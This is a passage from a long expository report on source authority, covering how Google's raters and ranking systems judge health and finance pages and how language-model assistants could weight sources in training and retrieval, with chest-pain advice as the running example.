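# Source Authority from Search Engines to Language Models: Rating, Training, Retrieval and Testing

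## What source authority is and where it can enter a language model

Source authority is the standing of a publisher or author as a reliable source on a given topic, apart from what any one page says. Search engines have used it to rank pages since the late 1990s, and they apply it most strictly to health, money and other subjects where a wrong answer can hurt someone. Assistants such as ChatGPT, which run on large language models, now answer many of the same questions. They learn from enormous amounts of text and often consult web pages as well. The companies that build them can give some sources more influence than others at several points in this process.

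Someone who types "When should I go to the emergency room with chest pain?" into a search engine gets a list of links. According to Google's guide to its results page, each text result can show the site's name and icon, its web address, the page title, a short extract, and Google's estimate of when the page appeared or last changed. The reader therefore knows before clicking that one page comes from the American Heart Association and another from HCA Florida Healthcare, and can take into account that a hospital chain sells emergency care.

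An assistant gives one composed answer. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search when a question would benefit from current information, and an answer that uses a search may include citations. If it neither searches nor cites, the reader can't tell whether the advice came from cardiologists, a forum or a blend of both. When citations do appear, OpenAI tells users to open them, check the date and turn to an authoritative source where accuracy matters. Readers have always had to do roughly the same work with a page of search results. Search results and composed answers are also merging. Google and other search engines now place an AI summary above the ranked links when people look up health information, as *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) describes.

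### Authority, provenance and what they are not

Provenance is the record of where a piece of text came from: the site, the author, the date and the type of publication. Authority is a judgement somebody makes using that record.

Advice on chest pain shows why source authority should take account of a page's date. The *Chest pain* page from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), last reviewed in August 2023, tells people to call 999 for sudden pain that does not go away, and gives no number of minutes. The August 2020 version specified pain that "lasts more than 15 minutes", and other organisations still publish that wording. WWL Teaching Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust reprints it in *Chest Pain*, a file from June 2026. Ireland's health service, the HSE, has it on a *Chest pain* page with a review date of August 2021. AXA Health, a private insurer, publishes the same sentences with no review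 date. A reader who sees the 15-minute rule in an assistant's answer cannot tell which version it came from.

An authoritative source can also be inaccurate. The HSE has as much standing on health as any body in Ireland, but its page still gives a threshold that the NHS has dropped. Authorities can disagree, too. The NHS advises a non-urgent appointment with a family doctor for chest pain that comes and goes, while the American Heart Association's *Warning Signs of a Heart Attack* lists discomfort that goes away and returns among the reasons to call 911. Ranking the two bodies by authority would not settle which advice to follow.

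Relevance, meaning how well a page fits the question, is also separate, and Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* lists it as a different factor from quality. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026), five experts reviewed answers that a Google model wrote for an Icelandic public service about the European Union. When the model searched the open web, the experts flagged at least one cited source in 65 of 187 answers, nearly always as untrustworthy or irrelevant. An answer's fluency and fit to the topic did not indicate whether its sources were sound. The study covered one service in a small language and used questions generated by a model, so the 35% rate may not hold elsewhere.

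People confuse authority most easily with popularity. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied about 171,000 conversations donated by users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. It found that the sites these assistants cite tend to rank higher in Tranco, a popularity ranking of web domains, than the search results as a whole, and it describes such sites as more authoritative. But the domains that dominate the results ChatGPT and Grok receive include reddit.com and youtube.com, where heavy traffic doesn't show that someone posting about cardiology knows the subject. Links from other sites, which Google's PageRank method counts, come closer to a judgement by fellow publishers, but they can be abused too. According to Google's white paper *How Google Fights Disinformation* (2019), spammers began paying each other for links once the company's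 founders had published the method.

Authority also depends on the topic. Google gives the example of a national news outlet, which may be authoritative on current events but less reliable on gardening.

### Why the source stands in for the facts

In a post on how it judges information quality, Google explains that its systems often cannot tell from the words or images alone whether something is exaggerated or incorrect. They look instead for signals of expertise and authority, because the company has found that sites with those qualities on a topic are less likely to publish false or misleading material. The white paper states more directly that the ranking system does not identify the factual accuracy of any given piece of content. Google gives the source more weight on topics where errors can do the most harm, which it calls Your Money or Your Life (YMYL). While a crisis is unfolding,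 it also puts authority ahead of freshness or an exact match of words.

The source provides a starting guess about a page, which further evidence can overturn. Search Engine Land's *How Google measures the authority of web pages* quotes the Google engineer Paul Haahr comparing two articles on the same subject, one in the Wall Street Journal and one on "some fly-by-night domain". With no other information, the Journal's article looks better. But pages soon acquire signals of their own, which generally outweigh what Google infers from the domain. Google's guide to its ranking systems similarly says that good signals for a whole site do not mean that all of its pages will rank highly.

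A modern language model can judge some claims from the text alone, because it reads far better than the software Google was describing in 2019 and can detect when a page contradicts itself or ten others. It still needs such a proxy for claims like the 15-minute rule, which is clear, calm and medically plausible, and whose wording contains no trace of the later revision. Einarsson and colleagues also describe a journalist who put an invented claim on a personal page and watched mainstream assistants repeat it as fact within a day. This is an anecdote, but checking who published the claim might have caught the error.

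### How an assistant comes by its knowledge

The US District Court for the District of Columbia's antitrust opinion in *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025) gives one of the plainest accounts of how search engines and language models work. It draws on testimony from expert witnesses and from executives of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers use huge amounts of text, mostly from public web pages, to adjust a model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. The data mixture is the share of that text that comes from each source or kind of source. Developers shape the mixture by removing spam and duplicates and by showing the model some texts more often than others. Fine-tuning comes later and changes how the model answers. Developers train it on examples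 of good answers, or grade its own answers and train it to give more like those with high grades.

The court lists the limits of a model's knowledge. A model cannot answer factually from information missing from its training text, it handles common facts better than obscure ones, and it loses some of what it was trained on. Its knowledge stops at a cutoff date, since retraining takes weeks or months. When it lacks the knowledge to answer, it may produce a hallucination, a made-up statement that sounds factual.

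The usual remedy is grounding, which means anchoring a model's output in factual information or an outside database. The common technique is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents when the user asks a question and gives them to the model to answer from. The court notes that people sometimes use "grounding" and "RAG" interchangeably. The assistant turns the user's prompt into a search query, sends it to a search engine, reads the results and writes an answer from them. This reduces hallucinations and lets the assistant use information from after the model's cutoff date.

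Retrieval also makes the answer depend on a search engine's ranking. Michael Schechter, a Microsoft vice president who works on Bing, testified that generative AI products treat search results as fact, so the quality of the results directly affects the quality of the answers. A colleague, Robert Cromwell, testified that Microsoft's Copilot assistant relies heavily on how Bing ranks pages. OpenAI had quality problems with outside search providers and began building its own index. Google grounds its Gemini models with FastSearch, which is faster than its full ranking but returns poorer results.

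None of this testimony included a measurement of how readily a model accepts the text it is given. Amani and colleagues found that the four platforms cited between 2% and 34% of the addresses that search returned and favoured popular sites, which gives some reason to think that assistants choose among results. But a page can influence an answer without being cited, and favouring popular sites is a poor substitute for judging which sources are reliable on chest pain.

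### Four places where weighting can act

Provenance weighting means giving text more or less influence on a system because of where it came from. An assistant's developer can do this when choosing training text, labelling it with its origin, deciding which answers to reward, or fetching documents for a question.

The choice of training text has the widest effect. If developers include more medical guidelines and fewer supplement shops, or show the guidelines to the model more often, the change can affect every later answer, including those the model gives without searching. But it leaves no citation, and correcting a single fact by changing the mixture requires training again. Copied advice can also undermine this choice. Models retain common facts better, so a model could learn the 15-minute rule from the trust, the HSE and AXA Health more firmly than it learns the replacement from one revised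 NHS page, unless the developers remove near-duplicates or give the original extra weight.

A source label is a marker of origin, such as a web domain, that developers attach to a document during training. Without labels, the model can't distinguish a sentence from the NHS from the same sentence from a supplement shop. Labels give it a chance to learn which domains go with which kinds of claim. They don't indicate which sources to prefer, so a later step has to make use of them. A label can also misstate where a text originated. For example, the old NHS text on AXA Health's site would go into training under the insurer's name.

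Developers can use rewards in fine-tuning to teach an assistant to search before it answers a medical question, to name the health agency it relies on, or to tell the user that British and American advice differ. Such training can affect behavior more than written instructions do. Amani and colleagues gave the same 1,000 prompts to several OpenAI models and swapped the instructions that tell each one when to search. o4-mini searched on 634 prompts under its own instructions and 478 under those of GPT-5.3-chat. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 under its own instructions and 169 under o4-mini's, so most of the difference came from the models themselves. Rewards cannot supply facts that are neither stored in the model nor retrieved, and their effect depends on what the graders check. A grader who looks only at fluency and fit will reward a smooth answer from a bad source, and the Icelandic results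 suggest that readers cannot tell from the answer itself that the source is bad.

Retrieval is the easiest place to intervene. A builder can restrict or re-rank the documents an assistant fetches without retraining anything, the documents can be current, and the answer can cite them. But restricting the documents reduces coverage. The Icelandic service had an archive of vetted articles that its experts trusted, but the articles dated from 2011 to 2013, and the model declined to answer when they were insufficient. In the same study, merely listing trusted domains in the model's instructions had little effect, raising those domains' share of citations from 12% to 21%.

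A retrieval rule also has no effect on answers a model gives from memory, which are common. GPT-5.3-chat ran a search for 140 of Amani and colleagues' 1,000 prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825; both models date from early 2026. In the donated ChatGPT conversations, health questions triggered a search less often than travel questions. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) reports that a model free to choose whether to search gave 17% of its substantive answers from memory with no citation, with the share ranging from 3% to 32% across question sets.

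Models can often answer correctly from memory. In *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025), a GPT model with an optional search tool named the capitals of 249 countries and territories without searching or making a mistake. Amani and colleagues found that answers scored higher on prompts where the models chose not to search, which suggests that the models are fairly good at skipping searches they don't need. But models also draw on memory in answers that do use search. At least 15% to 20% of the claims Amani and colleagues checked had no support in any page the search had returned. In ChatGPT's case, such claims averaged 2.84 out of 5 for factuality, compared with 3.47 for claims with a supporting citation beside them.

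An AI search service can fetch a page from the right site and still give the reader an outdated answer. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tested this by changing pages on its own server and asking AI search services about them again. OpenAI's service fetched the new page but still answered from the old one in about 60% of the follow-up questions, whereas Anthropic's never did. A builder who restricted a medical assistant to the NHS site would still need to check which version of the chest pain page it was quoting.

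## How search engines rate and rank sources on high-stakes topics

Google pays outside contractors to score its search results using a manual, the *General Guidelines* (2025), better known as the Search Quality Rater Guidelines. It explains how to recognise topics where bad information can hurt people, how to score a page, and how to find out whether the people behind it deserve trust. The edition of September 11, 2025 has 182 pages and was still current in October 2026, as Rijo reports in *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2026).

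Google reported about 16,000 raters in November 2023, including some 7,000 in North America. Outside vendors employ all of them. Pandu Nayak, then Google's vice president of search, testified in court that raters have to read the guidelines and take a test on them before starting. Google asks for an ordinary user's experience of the web in the rater's own region, thorough knowledge of the guidelines, and practice, but not medical or financial training. The procedure therefore has to work for raters who can't judge from their own knowledge whether a page about chest pain is right.

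Google kept the manual confidential at first. Copies leaked in 2008, 2011 and 2012, and Google published a short version in 2013 and the full text in 2015. In July 2018 it centered much of the manual's language about quality on expertise, authoritativeness and trust. Rijo notes that within weeks an update to the ranking systems sharply changed the rankings of health and medical sites. The timing suggests that the manual's writers and the engineers had the same goal, but doesn't prove it. In 2022 Google redefined YMYL around topics where people need a high level of accuracy to avoid significant harm, and added first-hand experience to the qualities that raters consider. Since March 2024 raters have treated significant factual errors as a sign that a page is untrustworthy. Google revised the YMYL definitions again in the 2025 edition and called the change minor, according to Search Engine Land's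 *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*.

### Deciding whether a topic is YMYL

A topic counts as YMYL if content about it could significantly affect people's health, financial stability or safety, or the welfare of society. The harm can fall on the reader, on someone the reader looks after, or on a group of people affected by what readers do.

A topic can qualify because it is dangerous in itself, such as self-harm or violent extremism, or because wrong information about it could cause harm. Google's examples of the second kind include the symptoms of a heart attack, how to invest money, what to do in an earthquake and who can vote. Google warns that on these topics even "mild inaccuracies" or less reliable sources could significantly affect someone's health, finances or safety. The outdated 15-minute rule for chest pain is a good example.

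Raters consider possible harms in four categories: health or safety; financial security; government, civics and society; and anything else that could hurt people or damage the welfare of society. The third category covers elections, trust in public institutions, and any informational topic about government or society that affects people's lives.

Most topics are not YMYL, and Google treats the matter as a spectrum. These are some of its own examples:

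| Kind of content | Clear YMYL | May be YMYL | Not or unlikely YMYL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Evacuation routes for a tsunami | Weather forecast | Music award winners |
| Advice | When to go to the emergency room | How often to replace a toothbrush | How often to wash jeans |
| News | Ongoing violence | A car accident | A local high school basketball game |
| Shopping and reviews | Buying prescription drugs | Review of a type of car | Buying pencils |

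In doubtful cases, a topic is probably YMYL if a careful person would seek out experts or highly trusted sources to prevent the harm that even minor inaccuracies might cause. It probably isn't YMYL if most people would be content to ask their friends about it casually.

The financial cost of a mistake matters less than the name "Your Money or Your Life" suggests. A car is among the largest purchases many people make, but Google puts car reviews in the middle of the spectrum because people commonly ask friends and family about cars. The question about friends is less reliable than the question about experts, because people also trade tips about diets and investments. A rater who went by habit alone would miss some risky topics, which the question about experts is meant to catch.

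Whether a topic counts as YMYL does not depend on what a particular page does. If a page about rainbows infects visitors' computers, rainbows are still not a YMYL topic, and the rater deals with the virus in a separate step, when checking the page for harm. Pages on clear YMYL topics get the most scrutiny, and faults that a rater might forgive on a page about jeans count heavily against them.

### Purpose, harm and main content

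A Page Quality task consists of a web address and a grid for recording observations. The rater explores the page and the site around it, then sets a slider. The slider's main positions are Lowest, Low, Medium, High and Highest, with a half-step between each adjacent pair.

The rater first considers the page's purpose. A page gets the Lowest rating if its purpose is harmful, if it deceives people about its purpose or who is responsible for it, or if it exists to make money with little or no attempt to help visitors. Advertisements alone don't lower the rating, since many sites could not survive without them.

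Raters should then check for harm and give health advice the Lowest rating if it contradicts well-established expert consensus and could result in serious harm or keep someone from a life-saving treatment. Google tells them to check pages on government, university and charity sites too, because harmful pages can seem official, expert or authoritative. If a rater recognises that a page is dangerous, it should get the Lowest rating even if its publisher has a strong reputation.

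If a page passes both checks, raters judge how well it achieves its purpose, and much of the rating depends on its main content. Main content is anything that directly serves the page's purpose, such as an article, a video, a calculator or a set of customer reviews. Raters spend a few minutes with it and try out any features, for example by adding a product to a shop's cart. They consider the effort, originality, and talent or skill that went into it. On informational pages they also consider accuracy, and on YMYL topics they look for consistency with well-established expert consensus. In October 2026, Google added a description of how raters judge main content to its advice for site owners, as Schwartz reports in *Google Updates Helpful Content Page With Main Content & EOT/SA* (2026).

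The rater's lack of training matters most when checking accuracy. Few contractors can tell by reading a page whether a 15-minute threshold agrees with current cardiology. They can compare the page with others, but several of those still give the old rule. A layperson can much more easily find out what other people think of the publisher, and Google requires raters to do so in every Page Quality task.

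### Reputation research outside the site

To research a site's reputation, raters search for its name while excluding results from the site itself, and may add a word such as "reviews". They look for news articles, encyclopedia entries, recommendations by experts and ratings from independent organisations. Google tells them to be sceptical of what sites claim about themselves, especially where there is a conflict of interest, and to trust reputable independent sources when the two disagree. If the site did not create the content, raters must also check the author's reputation. Degrees, citations, expert co-authors and recognition from peers count in favour of a professional.

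Reputation depends on the subject, so a rater assessing a medical page has to find out what people think of the publisher's medical information. On YMYL topics, raters should rely on the opinions of experts in the field, and a recommendation from a professional society is strong evidence of a good reputation. Google asks raters to ignore traffic statistics because they don't show whether a site's reputation is good or bad.

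Raters can use customer reviews to judge a business's reputation, but with some care, because owners can write reviews themselves or pay for them, and any large store will collect complaints. Google wants raters to read what the reviews describe and not just count the stars. Credible reports of fraud are evidence of an extremely negative reputation, but complaints about a rude clerk or a late parcel are not.

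A rater's search for reputation information often turns up nothing. This would be surprising for a large site or a well-known author, because people who publish professionally usually leave some trace. For a small local business, a community group or a person posting on a forum, Google treats the lack of information as neither good nor bad. The rater then pays extra attention to everything else, especially on YMYL topics.

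If a YMYL page gives no information about who is responsible for the site and its content, that alone justifies a Lowest rating. A small clinic that has no reputation because nobody has written about it can still get a good rating if it identifies itself and its content is sound. On forums and social media, an alias is enough to identify the author, though the rater can learn little from it about whether that person knows any medicine.

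### Experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust

The rater uses this evidence to judge E-E-A-T, which stands for experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust. Trust is central, and the other three support the judgement of it. Google defines trust as the extent to which a page is "accurate, honest, safe, and reliable". Experience is first-hand or life experience of the topic, such as having used the product under review. Expertise is the necessary knowledge or skill. An electrician has the expertise to rewire a house, for example, but an antique-home enthusiast may not. Authoritativeness is the extent to which people know the author or site as a go-to source.

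An untrustworthy page has low E-E-A-T however experienced, expert or authoritative its creator seems, so raters don't simply average the four qualities. Google gives the example of a financial scam, which is untrustworthy even if the scammer who created it is highly accomplished at running scams.

How much trust a page needs depends on what it is for. An online store needs secure payment and reliable customer service, while a joke on social media needs very little. An informational page on a clear YMYL topic has to be accurate. A conflict of interest can lower trust in any of these pages. For example, Google considers a product review by the manufacturer, or by an influencer the manufacturer pays, less trustworthy than a review by an ordinary owner.

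Most topics, chest pain among them, have no single official source. Passport renewal does, because one government page is the authority on it.

E-E-A-T also mixes facts about the source, such as a publisher's reputation, with facts about the page, such as its accuracy. Because a single sentence can change a page's accuracy while the publisher's reputation stays much the same, E-E-A-T can't serve as a ready-made score for whole publishers. *Explaining E-E-A-T* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as a target that ranking systems approximate and notes that no Google tool shows a number for it.

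### When first-hand experience is enough

Google holds pages on YMYL topics to a high standard, but writers do not have to be professionals to meet it. A page that shares first-hand experience of a clear YMYL topic can have high E-E-A-T, as long as it is trustworthy, safe and consistent with well-established expert consensus. People facing illness or money trouble also look for comfort and for others who have been through the same thing, and factual information from experts may not meet that need.

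Google uses pairs of examples to show when content on high-stakes topics needs expertise. People who have struggled to sleep in late pregnancy can share safe, non-medical tips, such as how to arrange pillows, but information on which sleep medications are safe should come from experts. Patients can describe how they are coping with treatment for liver cancer, but a comparison of the treatments, with the life expectancy under each, should come from specialists. Someone with no qualifications can make a funny video about the frustration of doing taxes, review a retirement savings service they have used, or explain why they vote in local elections. Instructions for completing tax forms, advice on which assets to invest in, and information on who is eligible to vote all require expertise.

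A survivor's account of a heart attack could earn a high rating even if the author has no medical background. But if the author also advises readers how long to wait before calling an ambulance, the page needs medical expertise, which surviving a heart attack doesn't provide. "My pain went away on its own" is a fair report of one person's experience but would be dangerous as advice. A rater can judge that sentence in the context of the whole page, but an assistant that copies it from a forum thread into an answer can lose the context that shows it is only a personal report.

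### Two pages about the emergency room

Suppose a rater receives a page from the Cleveland Clinic on when to go to the emergency room. Google lists this topic as clear YMYL, so the strictest standards apply. The page exists to inform people, which is a beneficial purpose. The rater checks that it doesn't discourage anyone from seeking urgent care, then judges whether it is clear, complete and consistent with expert consensus.

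The *General Guidelines* use the clinic's site as a worked example of how to research reputation. A search leads to a Wikipedia article that ranks the clinic among the top four hospitals in the United States, and news articles cited there confirm it. Google concludes that users can trust medical information on the site. This inference is reasonable but imperfect, because hospital rankings reflect how well a hospital is regarded for treating patients, and a good hospital can still neglect its web pages. A rater who followed the procedure would probably choose High or Highest. The clinic has a financial interest in emergency visits, but Google's examples of conflicts of interest involve people promoting products, and a rater would be unlikely to lower the page's rating if its advice agreed with that of medical societies.

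Now suppose the next page is a blog post with the same advice, on a site with no author, no "about" page and no contact details. A search for the blog's reputation finds nothing, which Google treats as neutral. The page still justifies a Lowest rating, even though its purpose is fine and its text may be entirely correct, because it covers a clear YMYL topic and nobody can tell who is responsible for it.

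A page is harder to rate when its blogger gives an alias and a few biographical details. Google accepts that some people have legitimate reasons for anonymity, particularly on personal sites. The rule about a complete lack of information wouldn't apply, but the page offers emergency advice without evidence of expertise. Low seems the most likely rating, because Google lists both a lack of E-E-A-T and an unsatisfying amount of information about the creator as characteristics of Low quality pages.

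The two pages could contain identical sentences and still get ratings at opposite ends of the scale. This makes sense for a reader who cannot check the advice and has to act quickly, though it may look unfair to the blogger. The procedure is less good at catching outdated advice from a reputable source. A rater can see within a minute or so that a page's owner is anonymous. But if the hospital's page still carried a rule that cardiologists had abandoned, a lay rater would have to notice that expert consensus had changed, and the hospital's name would give no reason to suspect it.

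### A site that asks for a Social Security number

AnnualCreditReport.com gives Americans free copies of their credit reports, the records of borrowing and repayment that lenders consult. Visitors enter their Social Security number to get one. A fraudulent site would ask for the same number, and a victim could suffer serious financial harm, so a rater has good reason to apply the standards for financial security.

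The rater has to look outside the site to resolve the question, because a scammer would state the same helpful purpose. Google considers contact information extremely important for sites that handle money, but a scammer can invent an address. A search that excludes the site's own pages leads to a Wikipedia article that describes the site as the only federally mandated and authorised source of free credit reports. That status gives the site the kind of authority that a government page has for passports, and it explains the request for a Social Security number.

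An imitator with a smoother design would fail at the same point, and it would get the Lowest rating if it misled visitors about who ran it. Google's examples of bad reputations include a similar case, a children's jungle gym shop that looks fine. A rater who searches further finds a very low score on a business review site, a news article about financial fraud, and complaints from customers who sent money and received nothing.

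The credit report example also shows how much raters depend on the judgement of others. All four of Google's examples of a positive reputation draw on Wikipedia articles. That works well for a famous hospital or a site that federal law singles out. A specialist clinic with no Wikipedia article and little press coverage has to rely on its own pages, which Google has told raters to treat sceptically.

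### How ratings reach the ranking

Google tells raters that no single rating can directly affect how a page appears in its results or move it up or down. This is mainly because people could never rate every page on the open web. Instead, Google uses the ratings in bulk to measure how well its systems work and to supply examples of helpful and unhelpful results.

Measurement also requires a second score, Needs Met, which rates how well a result serves the person who typed a particular query, on a scale from Fails to Meet to Fully Meets. An excellent page can score badly if it answers the wrong question. Raters judge on behalf of people who share their language and location, so their ratings can reflect local needs that a general ranking of authorities would miss. For example, an NHS page that says to call 999 is of little use to an American with chest pain, even though the NHS is a good source.

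Nayak testified that Google combines ratings of individual results into a score for each query, then combines those into a score for a whole sample of queries. This measure, called information satisfaction, runs from 0 to 100. He estimated that losing Wikipedia entirely would lower the score by about half a point. A change could therefore make results worse for rare medical emergencies while barely affecting the overall score, and engineers could miss the problem unless they looked at those queries separately.

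Google also runs side-by-side tests, in which raters see two sets of results for the same search, one from the current system and one from a version Google is testing, and say how helpful each is. It ran 124,942 of these tests in 2023, along with 719,326 search quality tests and 16,871 experiments on live traffic, and made 4,781 changes to Search as a result, according to the company's figures in Rijo. These figures don't measure how often a search about chest pain puts an authoritative page at the top.

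Google uses human raters' scores to train a ranking model as well as to measure the quality of its ordinary, unpaid results. The US District Court for the District of Columbia describes the model, RankEmbed, and a later version, RankEmbedBERT, in the antitrust opinion that also describes how assistants use search. Google trains the model on two main sources of data, the raters' scores and a percentage of 70 days of search logs, which record what people searched for and what they did with the results. The public text of the opinion leaves the percentage blank.

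RankEmbed is a deep-learning model, so it learns patterns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Models of this kind turn a query and a document into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that place texts with similar meanings close together. This lets RankEmbed find a good page even when the page lacks some of the query's words. Someone who searches for "tight chest climbing stairs" could get a page about angina that never mentions stairs. The court found that RankEmbed particularly improved answers to unusual queries, and that it gives better results than earlier ranking models although Google trained it on a hundredth as much data.

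Google's statement and the court's finding are compatible because of how training works. Suppose a rater gives the Cleveland Clinic page a high score for a search about emergency care. Google adds the score to a very large set of examples and adjusts the model until its predictions fit the set as a whole. The model then applies what it has learned to any page in the index, including the vast majority that no rater has ever opened. The clinic's page gets no bonus for its own rating and would almost certainly rank the same without it. But if raters consistently preferred one kind of page to another, the model could learn that preference and apply it across the index.

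When Google (2023) announced a new edition of the guidelines, it reminded site owners that raters help to evaluate its ranking systems and that their ratings "don't directly influence ranking". The word "directly" makes this true, but readers could easily miss that rater scores are among the main training data for a ranking model. John Mueller of Google summarized the guidelines better in May 2026, calling them insightful but "not a guide for search ranking" (quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google*, 2026), so publishers can't treat them as a list of what the software checks.

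It is also unclear how much RankEmbed learns about authority. The court's account of the training data does not separate Page Quality scores from scores for how well a result meets the searcher's needs. The strengths the court attributes to the model, understanding language and matching documents to queries, have more to do with relevance. So although raters' judgements enter the ranking through RankEmbed's training, the model may not have learned to tell a hospital's page from an anonymous blog.

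### PageRank and the quality score

Authority enters the ranking more clearly through Google's quality score. According to the court, Google combines simple signals, such as the number of clicks on a page or the words it contains, into more complex ones, and combines those again. The court compares this structure to a pyramid, with a few signals at the top that go into a page's final score, including quality, popularity and the output of models like RankEmbed.

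PageRank, one of the inputs to quality, estimates how good and authoritative a page is from the number of links to it and the importance of the pages they come from. In the original version, each page divides its score among the pages it links to. Ignoring a small correction, a page with a score of 6 and three outgoing links passes 2 to each. A link from an important page with few outgoing links therefore adds more to a page's score than a link from an obscure page with hundreds. The calculation repeats until the scores settle.

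An internal Google document that the court quotes describes PageRank a little differently, as a signal "relating to distance from a known good source". On this description, a site's PageRank depends on how close it is, by links, to sites that Google already considers good. If the NHS were one of those sites, a hospital trust that it linked to would be one step away, and a supplement shop that no reputable site linked to would be far away or unreachable. Like reputation research, this uses evidence from other publishers. But a link is much cruder evidence than an article about fraud, since a newspaper that exposes a bogus clinic may well link to it.

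PageRank appears to be a minor part of the quality score today, but the evidence for this is weaker than it first looks. During the hearing, the plaintiffs' lawyer asked Google's expert in computer science, James Allan, whether he understood that most of Google's quality signal "is derived from the webpage itself". The court cites the question as an apparent acknowledgement by the plaintiffs, in support of the narrower point that Google builds its quality measures largely from sources other than records of user behaviour. Nobody had to establish how much of the signal comes from the page, from links or from anything else.

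Google's raters have to look beyond a site to find out what independent people think of it. If the lawyer's premise is right, Google's software, which has to score an enormous number of pages, relies mostly on what it finds on each one. That can still work if reputable publishers tend to write pages with recognisable features, such as named medical reviewers and references to research. But a dishonest publisher can copy those features more easily than it can acquire a good reputation.

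Raters ignore traffic when they judge reputation, but Google's ranking uses a popularity signal. Two exhibits suggest that Google calculates it from visits made with its Chrome browser and from the number of links between pages, although the court heard no testimony on the details. Elizabeth Reid, the Google executive in charge of Search, called popularity and quality "fundamental ranking signals". A heavily visited page may therefore rank highly for reasons that a rater would have to disregard, so a high position in the results is not by itself evidence that Google considers the source an authority.

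Google still ranks sites through general systems and does not rule on individual sites. In November 2026 it opened a hub with information about ranking and a way for site owners to report problems with particular updates. Schwartz (2026) explains in *Google Search Ranking Hub, New Ranking Principles* that engineers will use the reports to look for systemic faults and will not treat them as appeals. A small clinic that ranks below a worse source can report the problem, but it can't ask a person to reconsider its reputation.

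Other companies can't get Google's judgements of quality from Google. The plaintiffs in the antitrust case asked the court to make Google share data with qualified competitors, including quality measures such as authoritativeness. The court refused to include those measures because they come mainly from Google's own engineering and have little to do with the user data that its unlawful contracts helped it collect. It did order Google to hand over a single snapshot of more basic information, such as web addresses, the dates when Google first saw and last crawled each page, and spam scores. Spam scores can help a competitor filter out junk, but they won't distinguish a cardiology society's website from a well-kept wellness blog.

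This matters to the developers of assistants, some of whom are building their own search indexes. OpenAI's Nick Turley testified that the company wanted to answer 80% of queries from its own index, and that the remaining 20% were particularly difficult because they depend on specific and often obscure sources. He told the court that OpenAI may not know that less common sources exist, and so may never discover what makes the best one.

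## Choosing a measure of source authority

Google doesn't share its quality score, so a company that builds an assistant needs its own way to tell a cardiology society from a well-kept wellness blog. It can count links, buy expert ratings of news sites, follow professional bodies and the medical evidence, or ask a language model to rate sources. Link counts cover most of the web but reflect little judgement about accuracy, while experts have rated only a tiny fraction of the web.

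### Links and audiences

Link data cost almost nothing. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, regularly publishes copies of much of the public web, which anyone can use to work out which sites link to which. A centrality score such as PageRank then measures how well connected each site is. *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2025) mapped 45 to 51 million domains, with at least a billion links, for each of three months in late 2024. It had expert scores for only 11,520 domains, about one for every 4,000 mapped.

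They used these scores to test how well links predict expert judgement. On a scale from 0 to 1, guessing the average score for every site gave a mean error of 0.167. A model trained on links alone reduced the error to 0.128, one trained on the sites' text to 0.118, and one trained on both to 0.111. Links therefore help predict credibility, but on their own they removed less than a quarter of the error. The links-only model's largest error was 0.763, enough to confuse one of the best sites with one of the worst.

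Links also change quickly. Only 19% of those that Kondrup and colleagues recorded appeared in all three months, so a builder would have to keep recalculating authority scores. Spammers can buy links, and an honest new clinic starts with almost none.

Audience data are another cheap option. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) uses DomainDemo, a dataset that describes the Twitter audiences of more than 129,000 domains. Bhadani, Flammini and colleagues (2020) propose treating a politically diverse audience as a sign of quality, because social media platforms often amplify poor content that like-minded people engage with. Fake accounts could imitate such an audience. Political diversity is also of little use as a signal in medicine, since a supplement shop can have customers from every party.

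### Expert ratings of news sites

Journalists at the company NewsGuard score news publishers from 0 to 100. According to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, they use nine criteria, including whether a site publishes false content, corrects its errors and separates news from opinion. A score below 60 marks a site as unreliable. According to NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings* page, the company covers more than 35,000 sources, which account for over 95% of online engagement with news.

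The website Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) rates outlets' factual reporting on a 10-point scale and also sorts outlets into three tiers of credibility. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tiers take account of traffic and longevity. A new outlet therefore starts with a disadvantage unrelated to its accuracy.

Both services need people to read and assess each site, which is slow and expensive. NewsGuard sells its data and limits what researchers can publish. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of ratings, but could print only five of NewsGuard's scores and had to leave NewsGuard out of its published combined score. A publisher can also raise its rating without improving its reporting, for instance by adding a corrections policy and labelling its opinion columns.

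The six sets mostly agree on which sites are better than others. Lin and colleagues found correlations between pairs of sets ranging from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.81 between NewsGuard and MBFC. These are some of the scores, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Ad Fontes Media is another company that rates news outlets.

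| Site | MBFC | Ad Fontes Media | Professional fact-checkers | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Chicago Tribune | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Before It's News | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

All the raters put the New York Times well above Breitbart, but the fact-checkers rate Common Dreams, a progressive news site, far lower than the others do. Such differences matter more under a fixed threshold. Applying NewsGuard's threshold of 60 would exclude 80% of the sites on the fact-checkers' list and 29% of those on Ad Fontes's, partly because the fact-checkers had picked mostly low-quality sites. A builder who combines lists has to set a separate threshold for each or convert them all to a common scale.

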